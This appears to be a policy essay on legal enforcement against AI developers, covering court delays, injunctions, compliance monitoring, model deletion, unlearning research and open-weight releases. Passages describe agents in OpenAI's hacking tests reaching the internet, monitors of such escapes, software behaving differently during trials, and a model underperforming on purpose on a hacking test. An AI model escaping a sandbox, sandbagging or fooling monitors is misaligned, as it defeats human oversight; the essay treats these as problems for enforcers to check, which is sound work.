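Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that slow courts favour AI developers. The main legal questions about AI were fairly obvious by late 2022, and most of them have plausible answers on both sides. While judges gathered facts, companies kept training models and businesses came to depend on them, creating what lawyers call reliance interests. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest more in AI in 2026 than the yearly output of all but 24 countries. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $4 billion to nearly $20 billion in about nine months. A ruling against the developers would have caused little disruption in 2023 but would now put a large industry at risk, and Wilf-Townsend thinks few judges would use their discretion to make one.

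His evidence includes *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the only copyright ruling that had cost an AI company a lot of money when he wrote. Judge William Alsup ruled against Anthropic for acquiring pirated books, which led to a $1.5 billion settlement, but he did not find that training itself broke the law.

*Bartz* supports the argument less than it may seem to. In June 2025, ten months after the authors sued, Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, reasoning that the model learned from them to write something different, much as a student does. Wilf-Townsend expects developers to get this result through delay, but here they got it from a fairly quick ruling.

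Other cases fit his account better. In February 2025 a federal judge rejected a fair-use defence by Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a search tool. Ross had closed four years earlier, after the lawsuit made it hard to raise money, so the ruling could not disrupt its business. But Ross had also built a direct rival to the product it copied, which may explain the result even if reliance played no part.

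In the Google case, the delay affected the remedy. The government sued in October 2020, and in September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. New competitors had appeared while the case was pending, which weakened the argument for a drastic order.

Reliance should matter less in People v. OpenAI than in a copyright suit. A ruling that training infringes copyright would threaten almost every model in use, whereas no customer depends on OpenAI's test machines having a route to the internet. The state has also framed its nuisance claim so that the judge would weigh the harm against the value of unsafe testing, which is much smaller than the value of AI. Reliance could matter more if developers come to run most of their research through agents, because an order pausing the agents would then stop much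 of the company's work and delay products its customers expect.

The plaintiff, California, also relies on the AI industry. AI-related venture capital in the state reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An attorney general may face more pressure to settle cheaply in 2029 than in 2026.

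Wilf-Townsend accepts that delay can also hurt developers. Hospitals that cannot tell who would pay for an AI tool's mistakes may decide not to use it. He also thinks Anthropic would have suffered lasting damage in its dispute with the Pentagon if it had not obtained a quick court order.

### Seventeen days for Anthropic

That dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the military and defence contractors. Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March 2026, and Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

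Lin could rule quickly because the case depended mainly on what officials had already written and said in public. She did not need server logs or a jury. A company that asks for a preliminary injunction has to show only that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair.

The quick order did not settle the dispute. The Pentagon had made another designation under a second statute, and Congress sends challenges under that statute straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. In August the California court ruled that the first designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence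 its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Anthropic won an order in 17 days and lost a ruling after 200 days, on largely the same facts. A company that wanted to use Claude in defence work had to plan for both outcomes.

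Judges can also refuse interim relief quickly. xAI filed its request to block California's training-data law on 16 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The judge refused it 48 days later, on 5 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The appeal has moved more slowly. The Knight Institute filed *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting greater transparency, with the appeals court in late July.

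California's attorney general has used the fast route, a preliminary injunction, against software companies before. In May 2020 the state and three cities sued Uber and Lyft in San Francisco Superior Court for treating their drivers as contractors, under the Unfair Competition Law. A judge granted the injunction 97 days later. The appeals court suspended it within ten days but upheld it in October. In November, before the order had taken effect, voters passed a ballot measure that let the companies keep treating drivers as contractors.

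The state could ask for the same kind of order against OpenAI, and California law would help. When a statute provides for injunctions and the government shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Uber's case was easier in one respect, because nobody seriously disputed how the drivers worked. To show that OpenAI's tests are currently unsafe, the state would need internal records, and it says the company has given it almost none.

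### The Commission's pace against X

The European Commission can issue an order without a judge, but its procedure can take almost as long as a trial. On 18 December 2023 it opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act. It sent its preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, 718 days after it began. The breaches concerned misleading paid check marks, a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data, all of which outsiders could largely observe. By then the Commission had still not decided the harder questions about illegal content and the manipulation of information.

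The European Commission spends much of an investigation making sure its decision can survive a court challenge. The company has a right to see the Commission's file and reply, and officials check their reasoning against what the EU courts have required in earlier cases. The decision then binds the company during an appeal unless a court suspends it. The Commission opened proceedings over Google's shopping service in 2010, issued its decision in June 2017 and had to defend it in court until September 2024, but Google changed its search results in 2017.

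The AI Act's rules for model providers set no deadline for a final decision. If the Commission opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in January 2027 and took as long as it did in the X case, it would decide around the beginning of 2029. A trial in California might begin a few months later.

### Shortening the wait

Wilf-Townsend suggests several remedies, among them faster court procedure, clearer rules and more use of administrative agencies.

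Some American courts are already much faster than the median. In 2025 the median time to a civil trial was 16.4 months in the federal court for southern Florida and 17.9 months in the one for eastern Virginia (Tata, 2026, *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*). Judges in eastern Virginia set early trial dates and rarely move them. AI cases can keep to a tight schedule too. Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024 for abandoning its original non-profit mission, and a jury decided in May 2026 that he had waited too long to sue (The Sacramento Bee, 2026).

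A short timetable helps whichever side already has the evidence. In People v. OpenAI that side is OpenAI, so the state would gain from an early trial only if the judge also made the company hand over its test records in the first few weeks. California already tells its courts to resolve environmental challenges to certain large building projects within 270 days where feasible, including appeals. But judges in those cases review a file that a public agency has already compiled, and they need little or no discovery. A similar law for AI would need someone to compile the file beforehand, which independent verification organisations could do if the legislature adopts the November proposals.

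Bright-line rules shorten a trial by leaving the court fewer questions to decide. Under nuisance law, a judge has to weigh the harm from OpenAI's tests against their value, and each side will bring experts on both. If a statute simply banned contact between agents under test and outside machines, the company's own chronology, in which agents reached the internet on 26 May, would come close to proving a breach. A judge might then decide the case without a trial. The statute would still face constitutional challenges, and engineers would soon find cases that its drafters had not foreseen. Wilf-Townsend pairs bright lines with safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it meets set conditions. These also save time, since a judge can dismiss a case against a company that has clearly met the conditions.

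If an agency's order binds a developer while courts review it, the developer has a reason to seek a quick ruling, whereas a developer that can carry on until judgment benefits from each motion that prolongs the case. The drawback is that a mistaken order also takes effect at once, as Anthropic's customers found when the Commerce Department's letter took two models offline in June. Review can also be slow. Since 2024, federal judges have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so they must decide for themselves what a vague safety duty means.

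The US Constitution also limits what an agency may do on its own. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the federal securities regulator could not impose penalties for fraud in its own tribunal, because the defendant had a right to a jury. The decision concerned monetary penalties, so agencies have more room to order software fixes. The jury right it relied on also does not bind the states in civil cases. California could therefore let an agency order safeguards immediately and leave the fines to the attorney general.

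The state could try for a faster result without waiting for a new law by asking the San Francisco judge for a preliminary injunction on a single point that OpenAI's published report already supports. For example, the injunction could ban hacking tests unless a second model reviews the agents' risky actions before they take effect. OpenAI had this safeguard but did not use it on the July test. Since OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards, it would struggle to argue that such an order would harm it much.

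## Checking that an order is obeyed

If the San Francisco court ordered OpenAI to secure its test environments, the company would report that it had done so. The state would need a way to verify this, and to check again each time OpenAI changed its software. American enforcers have had this problem with Microsoft, Apple and Tesla. Checking Microsoft's compliance took more than eight years, and checking Apple's continues. The regulator that obtained a software fix from Tesla was investigating the fix itself within five months.

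### Microsoft's protocol documents

In 2002 Microsoft settled the US government's antitrust case over its dominance of personal-computer operating systems, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered a five-year consent decree that November. One provision required Microsoft to license to competitors its communications protocols, the rules by which a Windows PC exchanges messages with a server. The documentation had to be good enough for the competitors' engineers to write a server program that worked properly with Windows.

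The antitrust decree against Microsoft created a Technical Committee of three software experts to monitor compliance. The government plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two picked the third. Microsoft paid the costs and provided an office on its campus. Committee members could read the Windows source code, interview employees and hire engineers, but had to keep what they learned confidential. The decree also barred anyone from using their findings as evidence in court, so government lawyers would have had to prove any breach the committee found with other evidence.

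By early 2006 the committee was checking in two ways that the documents were complete, according to a status report in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2006). Its engineers tried to write working programs from the documents alone, and when they got stuck, something was usually missing from the documents. They also compared the documents with the messages that Windows machines sent. They logged each gap or error as a "technical documentation issue" for Microsoft to fix.

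In a 2006 filing, the U.S. Department of Justice recalled the plaintiffs' concern that Microsoft was unable to turn the committee's work into better documents in time. Much of the difficulty probably came from describing software that programmers had extended for years without a full written specification. The writers had to work out the rules from the code, including how a server responds to a faulty message. Microsoft offered licensees free access to its server source code, and the plaintiffs thought the offer constructive. But an engineer can't tell from the code alone which parts of Windows's behavior a compatible program must copy. Microsoft then started rewriting the documents and was still doing so in 2008, according to another status report in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2008).

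The judge kept extending the decree because the documents were not ready. In 2006 she added two years to the protocol provisions, though the Justice Department said this was not because Microsoft had failed to comply (*Microsoft Antitrust Settlement Extended*). In January 2008 she extended the other expiring provisions to November 2009, citing "extreme and unforeseen delay" in the documentation (Galli, 2008, *Microsoft Gets Two More Years of Court Oversight*). The Justice Department then requested at least 18 months more, and Microsoft agreed (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Requests Extension of Microsoft Final Judgment*). Oversight ended in May 2011, eight and a half years after it began. The department had reported only weeks earlier that engineers were still resolving known issues (U.S. Department of Justice, 2011).

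Microsoft also had to credit royalties back to its licensees until the government declared the documents "substantially complete", but the royalties were nominal, according to CodeGuru's *DoJ May OK Microsoft to Collect Protocol Royalties*. The prospect of more years under supervision was probably a stronger incentive. According to a later status report from the U.S. Department of Justice, the documents had been downloaded more than 800,000 times and 53 companies had patent licences, 15 of which were shipping products. Competitors could evidently use the documents, but these figures do not measure how much competition resulted.

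The European Commission also demanded this information from Microsoft, fining it €280.5 million in 2006 for incomplete documentation and €899 million in 2008 for having charged too much for it. An EU court later cut the second fine to €860 million. In 2007, an EU court annulled the Commission's requirement that Microsoft pay for an independent monitoring trustee with its own access to documents and source code, because the Commission could not hand its investigative powers to an outsider. That ruling would complicate any attempt by the AI Office to impose a Technical Committee on a developer. The office could instead use its own officials, or the developer could accept a monitor in binding commitments.

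### Apple's 27 percent commission

Microsoft at least had to produce something engineers could test. The injunction against Apple only forbade a practice, and Apple decided what would replace it.

Apple takes a commission, usually 30 percent, on digital goods that customers buy inside iPhone apps, and it used to forbid developers from pointing customers to a cheaper way to pay. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 and lost most of its claims. But in September 2021 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in northern California, ordered Apple to stop prohibiting "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that lead to other payment systems. Appeals delayed the order until January 2024.

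According to the rulings reprinted in Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Apple then allowed links but charged 27 percent on anything a customer bought within seven days of following one. On a $10 purchase inside the app, the developer kept $7.00. Through a link it kept $7.30 but had to pay its own payment processor, so if processing cost 40 cents, it ended up with $6.90. Apple knew that processing would cost developers more than the three percentage points it had taken off its commission. It also banned links that looked like buttons, limited the wording of links to five templates, kept links off the pages where people buy things, and put a warning screen in front of the payment site. It had calculated how many customers a developer could lose along the way before links stopped being worth offering.

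Epic went back to the judge in March 2024. At a hearing that May, Apple justified the rate with a consultant's report. Gonzalez Rogers became suspicious and ordered Apple to hand over every document about the decision. Apple claimed legal privilege over many of them, but withdrew or lost most of those claims. The documents indicated that Apple had chosen the rate in July 2023, six months before the date on the report, and that employees had discussed how to make the warning screen "scarier". On 30 April 2025, more than 15 months after the injunction took effect, she held Apple in contempt. She also found that a vice-president had lied under oath, and asked federal prosecutors to investigate him and the company.

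Anyone with an iPhone could see the new links and warnings as soon as they appeared, but proving that Apple had designed them to fail required internal documents. Apple handed those over only because the judge already knew the case well enough to doubt Apple's witnesses.

The commission is still in dispute. In December 2025 the federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding but told Gonzalez Rogers to work out what fee Apple could charge, and suggested she consider using a technical committee. Apple proposed 15 percent in August 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*). Articles collected in Tsai's *Apple Granted Stay Over External Purchase Fee* (2026) report that by November Epic was accusing Apple of withholding 122,000 documents, including some on how Apple had arrived at its proposed rates, and that Epic was asking for daily fines.

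### How contempt works and what it costs

Someone who thinks a company has disobeyed an injunction asks the judge who issued it to hold the company in contempt. In a federal court, the accuser must show the violation by clear and convincing evidence. The company has a defence if there was a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order covered its conduct.

Civil contempt makes a company comply or pay for the harm it caused. The judge can impose a fine for every day of disobedience, but the company must be able to end the penalty by obeying. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, and it requires a prosecutor and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The appeals court overturned Gonzalez Rogers's permanent ban on commissions because Apple could not lift the ban by behaving better, which made it look like a punishment. She could have banned commissions until Apple proposed a reasonable one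 and she approved it. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court similarly threw out $52 million in fines against a union that had repeatedly broken a detailed strike injunction, because the fines punished past acts and the union had not had a jury trial.

While the ban was temporarily in effect, Apple collected nothing on external-link payments for nearly a year and told the Supreme Court that the order was costing it billions, according to The Next Web (2026). A daily fine has to exceed what the company gains by disobeying. If a company has $50 billion in annual revenue and a tenth of it comes from a forbidden model, the model brings in $13.7 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would be cheaper than obeying.

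California's state courts have weaker enforcement powers. Epic's injunction rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, as the claim against OpenAI partly does, but a federal judge enforces it with federal powers. A California state judge who finds a company in contempt can usually fine it no more than $1,000 for each act. The Unfair Competition Law adds up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in $6,000 about every four seconds. The judge could treat each forbidden test run as a violation, so 10,000 runs could cost the company $60 million. The judge can also jail a person who refuses to do something the order requires, if they are able to do it, until they comply. An executive may take that more seriously than a fine.

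The US Supreme Court will soon decide whether a company can be in civil contempt for violating the "spirit" of a federal injunction when the text does not address what the company did (U.S. Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). The justices will hear argument on 11 January 2027, according to The News International's *Apple vs Epic*.

Apple argues that fairness requires explicit notice and that the injunction never mentioned commissions. The appeals court answered that such a rule would let a company keep inventing evasions and force its opponent to seek a new order each time. Epic Games (2026) also argues that Apple violated the injunction's text. A dictionary the appeals court consulted gives "severely hinder" as one meaning of "prohibit", and a fee that nobody can afford fits that definition. The Justice Department would uphold the contempt finding for some of the link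 restrictions but not for the commission (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Partially Backs Apple In Epic High Court Contempt Case*). A coalition led by Utah supports Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order* notes that the ruling will matter to companies that settle with the federal government, because settlements often contain long injunctions. If Apple wins, an enforcer will have to anticipate each way around an order and list it in the order, which is hard for software that changes every week.

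### Tesla's recall by software update

The road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot on 13 August 2021, according to Teslarati. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Some drivers had crashed into emergency vehicles parked at earlier accidents. Over two years, NHTSA examined roughly 1,000 crashes and found that the system gave drivers a false sense of security (ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*). It raised its concerns with Tesla in meetings starting on 16 October 2023, and on 12 December Tesla filed a recall of every car it had built with Autopilot, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

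Tesla sent the fix to the cars as a software update, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. The update added warnings and could suspend a driver's use of Autosteer if the driver repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) records that 2,002,587 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.6 percent, had the update by July 2025. This figure doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road.

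In April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's Autopilot recall had worked. At least 20 cars had crashed after receiving the update. When NHTSA tested the software with the driver-monitoring camera covered, it found no difference between the old and new versions in when the warnings began (PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults*, 2024). Owners also had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it.

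The covered-camera test is better evidence of whether the fix worked than the crashes are. Some of the two million cars would crash even if the fix worked well, so NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile before and after the update. In the camera test, testers put the old and new software in the same situation and saw the same response. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Philip Koopman, who had testified against Toyota in the Bookout case, accused Tesla of doing as little as it could get away with.

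Tesla had described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient" to prevent misuse, which is too vague to test. If the recall had set a maximum delay between a driver looking away and the first warning, even with the camera covered, NHTSA could have tested one updated car before two million received the software.

### Writing an order that someone can check

The Technical Committee could test a document against a running copy of Windows, so Microsoft could not settle a dispute by saying it had tried hard. The committee's engineers worked on the problem year-round with access to the source code, while Gonzalez Rogers had to wait months for Apple's documents. She partly made up for this by keeping the case, since she already knew the App Store and her injunction reserved her power to enforce and change it. Kollar-Kotelly received regular status reports and could extend the decree. NHTSA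 had engineers but no judge supervising the recall, so when it doubted the fix, it had to open a new inquiry and begin by requesting information from Tesla.

An order that only told OpenAI to install monitoring systems, as California has asked, would repeat the weakness of the Tesla recall, because the company could install a monitor on every test machine and still miss escapes. A better order would define a result that inspectors could test. For example, they could run a harmless program on the test machines that tries to contact an outside server, and require that an alarm sound and staff stop the program within ten minutes. If the monitor passed 29 such trials in a row, the inspectors could say with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 90 percent of attempts of that kind. The trials would have to be unannounced, so that staff and software could not behave differently during a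 trial, as Volkswagen's engines did in the laboratory. Inspectors would also need to invent new escapes regularly, since a company could tune its monitor to the old ones.

Such an order would need inspectors who can enter without an appointment, and California's proposed verification organisations could supply them. Their findings should be admissible in court, which the Technical Committee's were not. The order should end once the monitor has passed inspection for a set period, not on a fixed date. Microsoft's decree had a fixed date, and the plaintiffs repeatedly had to ask the judge to extend it.

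### Confirming that a model is gone

When the Federal Trade Commission orders a company to delete a model, it relies mainly on the company's sworn statement that it has done so. A false statement is a crime, but someone first has to discover that it is false. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copies may also remain in backups, on the servers that run the model for customers, and with cloud companies.

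An inspector cannot search every place a copy might be, but can check the company's records against one another. The log of who copied the weights should match the list of deleted copies. If the company has always stored the weights in encrypted form, it can destroy the keys while an inspector watches, which makes every encrypted copy useless, including any that nobody remembers. Any unencrypted copy that an employee saved would still work.

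Models a company built from the deleted one are harder to find, but researchers have recently developed tests of ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the internal workings of two models to judge whether they started from the same random weights. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 public models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that does not require the suspect model's weights. A model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than earlier text, and models built from it inherit this pattern. Anyone who knows the order of the original training data can look for the pattern in a suspect model's responses. The method gave very strong evidence of ancestry for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models.

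Both tests need a record of the original. Destroying every trace of the model would also destroy the means of checking, so an enforcer should first seal a copy of the training order and enough information to recognise the model. The tests would also probably miss a model that the company trained from new random weights on the old model's answers. Only the company's records of where its training data came from would reveal this, and an inspector could not clear such a model just by reading the data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes a model that was made to prefer owls and then wrote lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, but only when both models had started from the same base.

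A developer facing a deletion order will often propose to make the model forget the offending data and keep the rest, which researchers call unlearning. Experiments so far give an enforcer little reason to accept the usual methods. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on the others, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that a little fine-tuning could restore knowledge that standard scores had indicated was forgotten.

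Training a new model removes a skill more durably than suppressing it in an existing one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues suppressed a skill in a model, damaged a copy's weights with random noise, and trained the copy to imitate the suppressed model. On simple language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning the skill about as well as a model trained from scratch without it, and took 60 to 80 percent as much computation to train. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data before training began. The resulting models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, though they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Both experiments used models far smaller than those of frontier developers.

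Checking whether a company has deleted one person's data is harder still. Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested strong versions of a technique that guesses whether a given text was in a model's training data. Given one text that was in the training data and one that was not, the technique would identify the right one less than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A company could therefore truthfully call a positive result weak evidence, and an enforcer could not treat a negative result as proof of deletion.

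Anvith Thudi and colleagues (2022) showed that training on different data can lead to essentially the same weights, so even in principle an auditor cannot confirm deletion from the finished weights alone. They concluded that an auditor has to examine how the company carried out the unlearning. An order should therefore require the company to retrain the model using only data from an approved list and to keep records detailed enough for an inspector to repeat parts of the run. The company could use a faster, cheaper method if it first showed that further training could not bring the forgotten material back.

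### When a new model replaces the one in the order

A developer may retire the model that an order names and release another. A federal injunction binds a company, its staff and anyone who knowingly helps them, so a rule about how OpenAI runs its tests would apply to any model it tested. A rule about a named model is easier to escape, and federal courts disagree about how easy that should be.

In 2010 a judge blocked the US government's temporary ban on deep-water drilling, and officials soon issued a nearly identical one. The appeals court for Texas and Louisiana held in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2013) that this was not contempt, because the injunction as written covered only the old ban. The appeals court for the western states was stricter in *Institute of Cetacean Research v. Sea Shepherd* (2014). It held anti-whaling activists in contempt because, after it ordered them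 to stay away from whaling ships, they transferred assets to another entity that carried on the campaign. The Supreme Court's answer in Apple's case may settle which approach federal judges follow, but it will not bind California's courts when they enforce state law.

Patent judges have already had to decide when new software counts as the old product. EchoStar, a satellite-television company, lost a patent case to TiVo over video recorders and rewrote its software. In *TiVo v. EchoStar* (2011), a federal appeals court held that a judge should first compare the parts of the product that had infringed with their replacements. If they differ significantly, the patent owner has to bring a new case. Otherwise, the judge can find contempt if the new version also infringes. The injunction had also required EchoStar to disable recording on boxes already in customers' homes. EchoStar had not done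 so, and the court upheld contempt for that regardless of whether the new software infringed.

The TiVo test could work for AI models if the original ruling identified the fault precisely, such as a model's willingness to attack outside systems. An inspector could then run the same trials on the new model. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model whatever its provider does to it after the large pre-training run. A request under Article 93 should therefore still apply after fine-tuning or a change of name, but the Commission would probably have to begin again with a model from a new pre-training run.

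| An order covers | How an inspector identifies a covered model | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One named model | Compares the weights with a recorded fingerprint | A slightly altered copy under another name |
| Any model built from its weights or answers | Runs ancestry tests and reads data records | A new model trained by the same methods on other data |
| Any model above a set score on a hacking test | Runs the test | A model that performs badly on purpose |
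| Any agent that runs commands on the company's machines | Reads the logs of those machines | Tests that an independent contractor runs elsewhere |

An order could combine several of these definitions, and the broadest would need an end date or a way for the company to apply for release. But a fixed end date can leave later releases unsupervised. When the Justice Department asked to extend the Microsoft decree to May 2011, techpartner.news pointed out that supervision would continue past the release of Windows 7 but end well before the next version. A frontier developer releases new models much more often than Microsoft released Windows, so a judge might do better to require checks on the next three major models than to require them for three years.

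## Code that is already public or written abroad

An order to change software depends on a company that controls the software and has something to lose where the order applies. If other people already have copies, the company can comply fully with almost no effect. If the company is abroad, it may not even reply. American officials faced the problem of copies in the 1990s, when they tried to control encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them.

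### Encryption and the first rulings on code

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), free software that let anyone encrypt email so strongly that most governments could not read it. A friend posted it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. American law then classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for almost three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, because officials did not treat printed pages as munitions. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

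Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because the same rules required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so the licence was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that the panel did not extend this protection to machine code. The ruling binds no later court, because the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did.

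Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In his case, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges must also consider what the code does when someone runs it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

That qualification mattered in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The appeals court in New York agreed that code can be speech, but it upheld an order barring him from posting the program or linking to copies elsewhere, because the order was aimed at what DeCSS did. The order did not bind the hundreds of other websites that had carried the program.

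### Files that print a gun

In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department made the company take them down. The company sued, and the department settled in 2018. New Jersey's attorney general then threatened to sue the company, and that November the state made it a crime to send such files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed gun manufacturer.

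The company spent more than seven years fighting New Jersey, much of it over whether a Texas or a New Jersey court should hear the case. It lost in the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The judges held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Defense Distributed had listed many kinds of file, from plain text to models ready to print, without explaining what anyone expressed with them. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add those facts, and it declined.

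The ruling upheld the dismissal of the case without deciding whether a better-drafted complaint would succeed. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that it improved technology companies' chances of claiming protection, because the judges confirmed that some code is protected. In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something is protected without further proof that it is expressive. The justices had not agreed to hear the case when The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* reported the request.

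Because of New Jersey's actions, the company's website now screens visitors and refuses the files to people in the state who lack a federal firearms licence. The state has no such power over people who copied the files in 2013.

### A program nobody can switch off

Tornado Cash is a set of programs that hide who is paying whom in cryptocurrency. They run on Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers copy and update together. Users put a fixed sum into a common pool and later use a secret password to withdraw the same sum to a different address. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match a withdrawal to a deposit. In 2020 the developers held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed the developers' power to alter at least twenty of the programs, including the pools.

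In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges held that property must be something a person can own, and that a program does not qualify if nobody can alter it, remove it or keep others from using it. They also observed that the programs had kept running under the sanctions, so the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

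The decision protects much less than it may seem to. The users had dropped their free-speech claim on appeal, so the court did not rule on it. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the reasoning would probably not apply to a service whose operators keep some control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the ability to upgrade their code may expose it to sanctions. This gives developers a reason to give up that ability, but an enforcer would want them to keep it so that someone can fix faults.

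Prosecutors also charged the developers, and in August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and to violate sanctions. CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash* reports that Judge Katherine Polk Failla has set a retrial on those charges for 26 April 2027 and has not yet decided whether the conviction stands. Storm's lawyers rely on a Supreme Court ruling of March 2026 that an internet provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement, not merely because it knew about it. If courts applied that test to AI, a laboratory that published a general-purpose model would seldom be liable for what strangers did with it.

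In 2024, a Dutch court had already sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. Neither prosecution could remove the pools from Ethereum, but either may discourage other programmers from writing similar software.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of them, much as the Tornado Cash developers did with their code. Anyone with a gigabit connection can download the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model in about four and a half hours, faster than most judges could issue an order. Users can then fine-tune the safeguards away. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies kept circulating.

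New capabilities now appear in downloadable models after a short delay. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be longer.

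Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can train on the public questions. On any of these figures, an enforcer that first sees a dangerous ability in a closed model has less than a year before people can download something similar. The European Commission took 187 days to issue its interim order against Meta over WhatsApp, twice the gap that Raschka measured.

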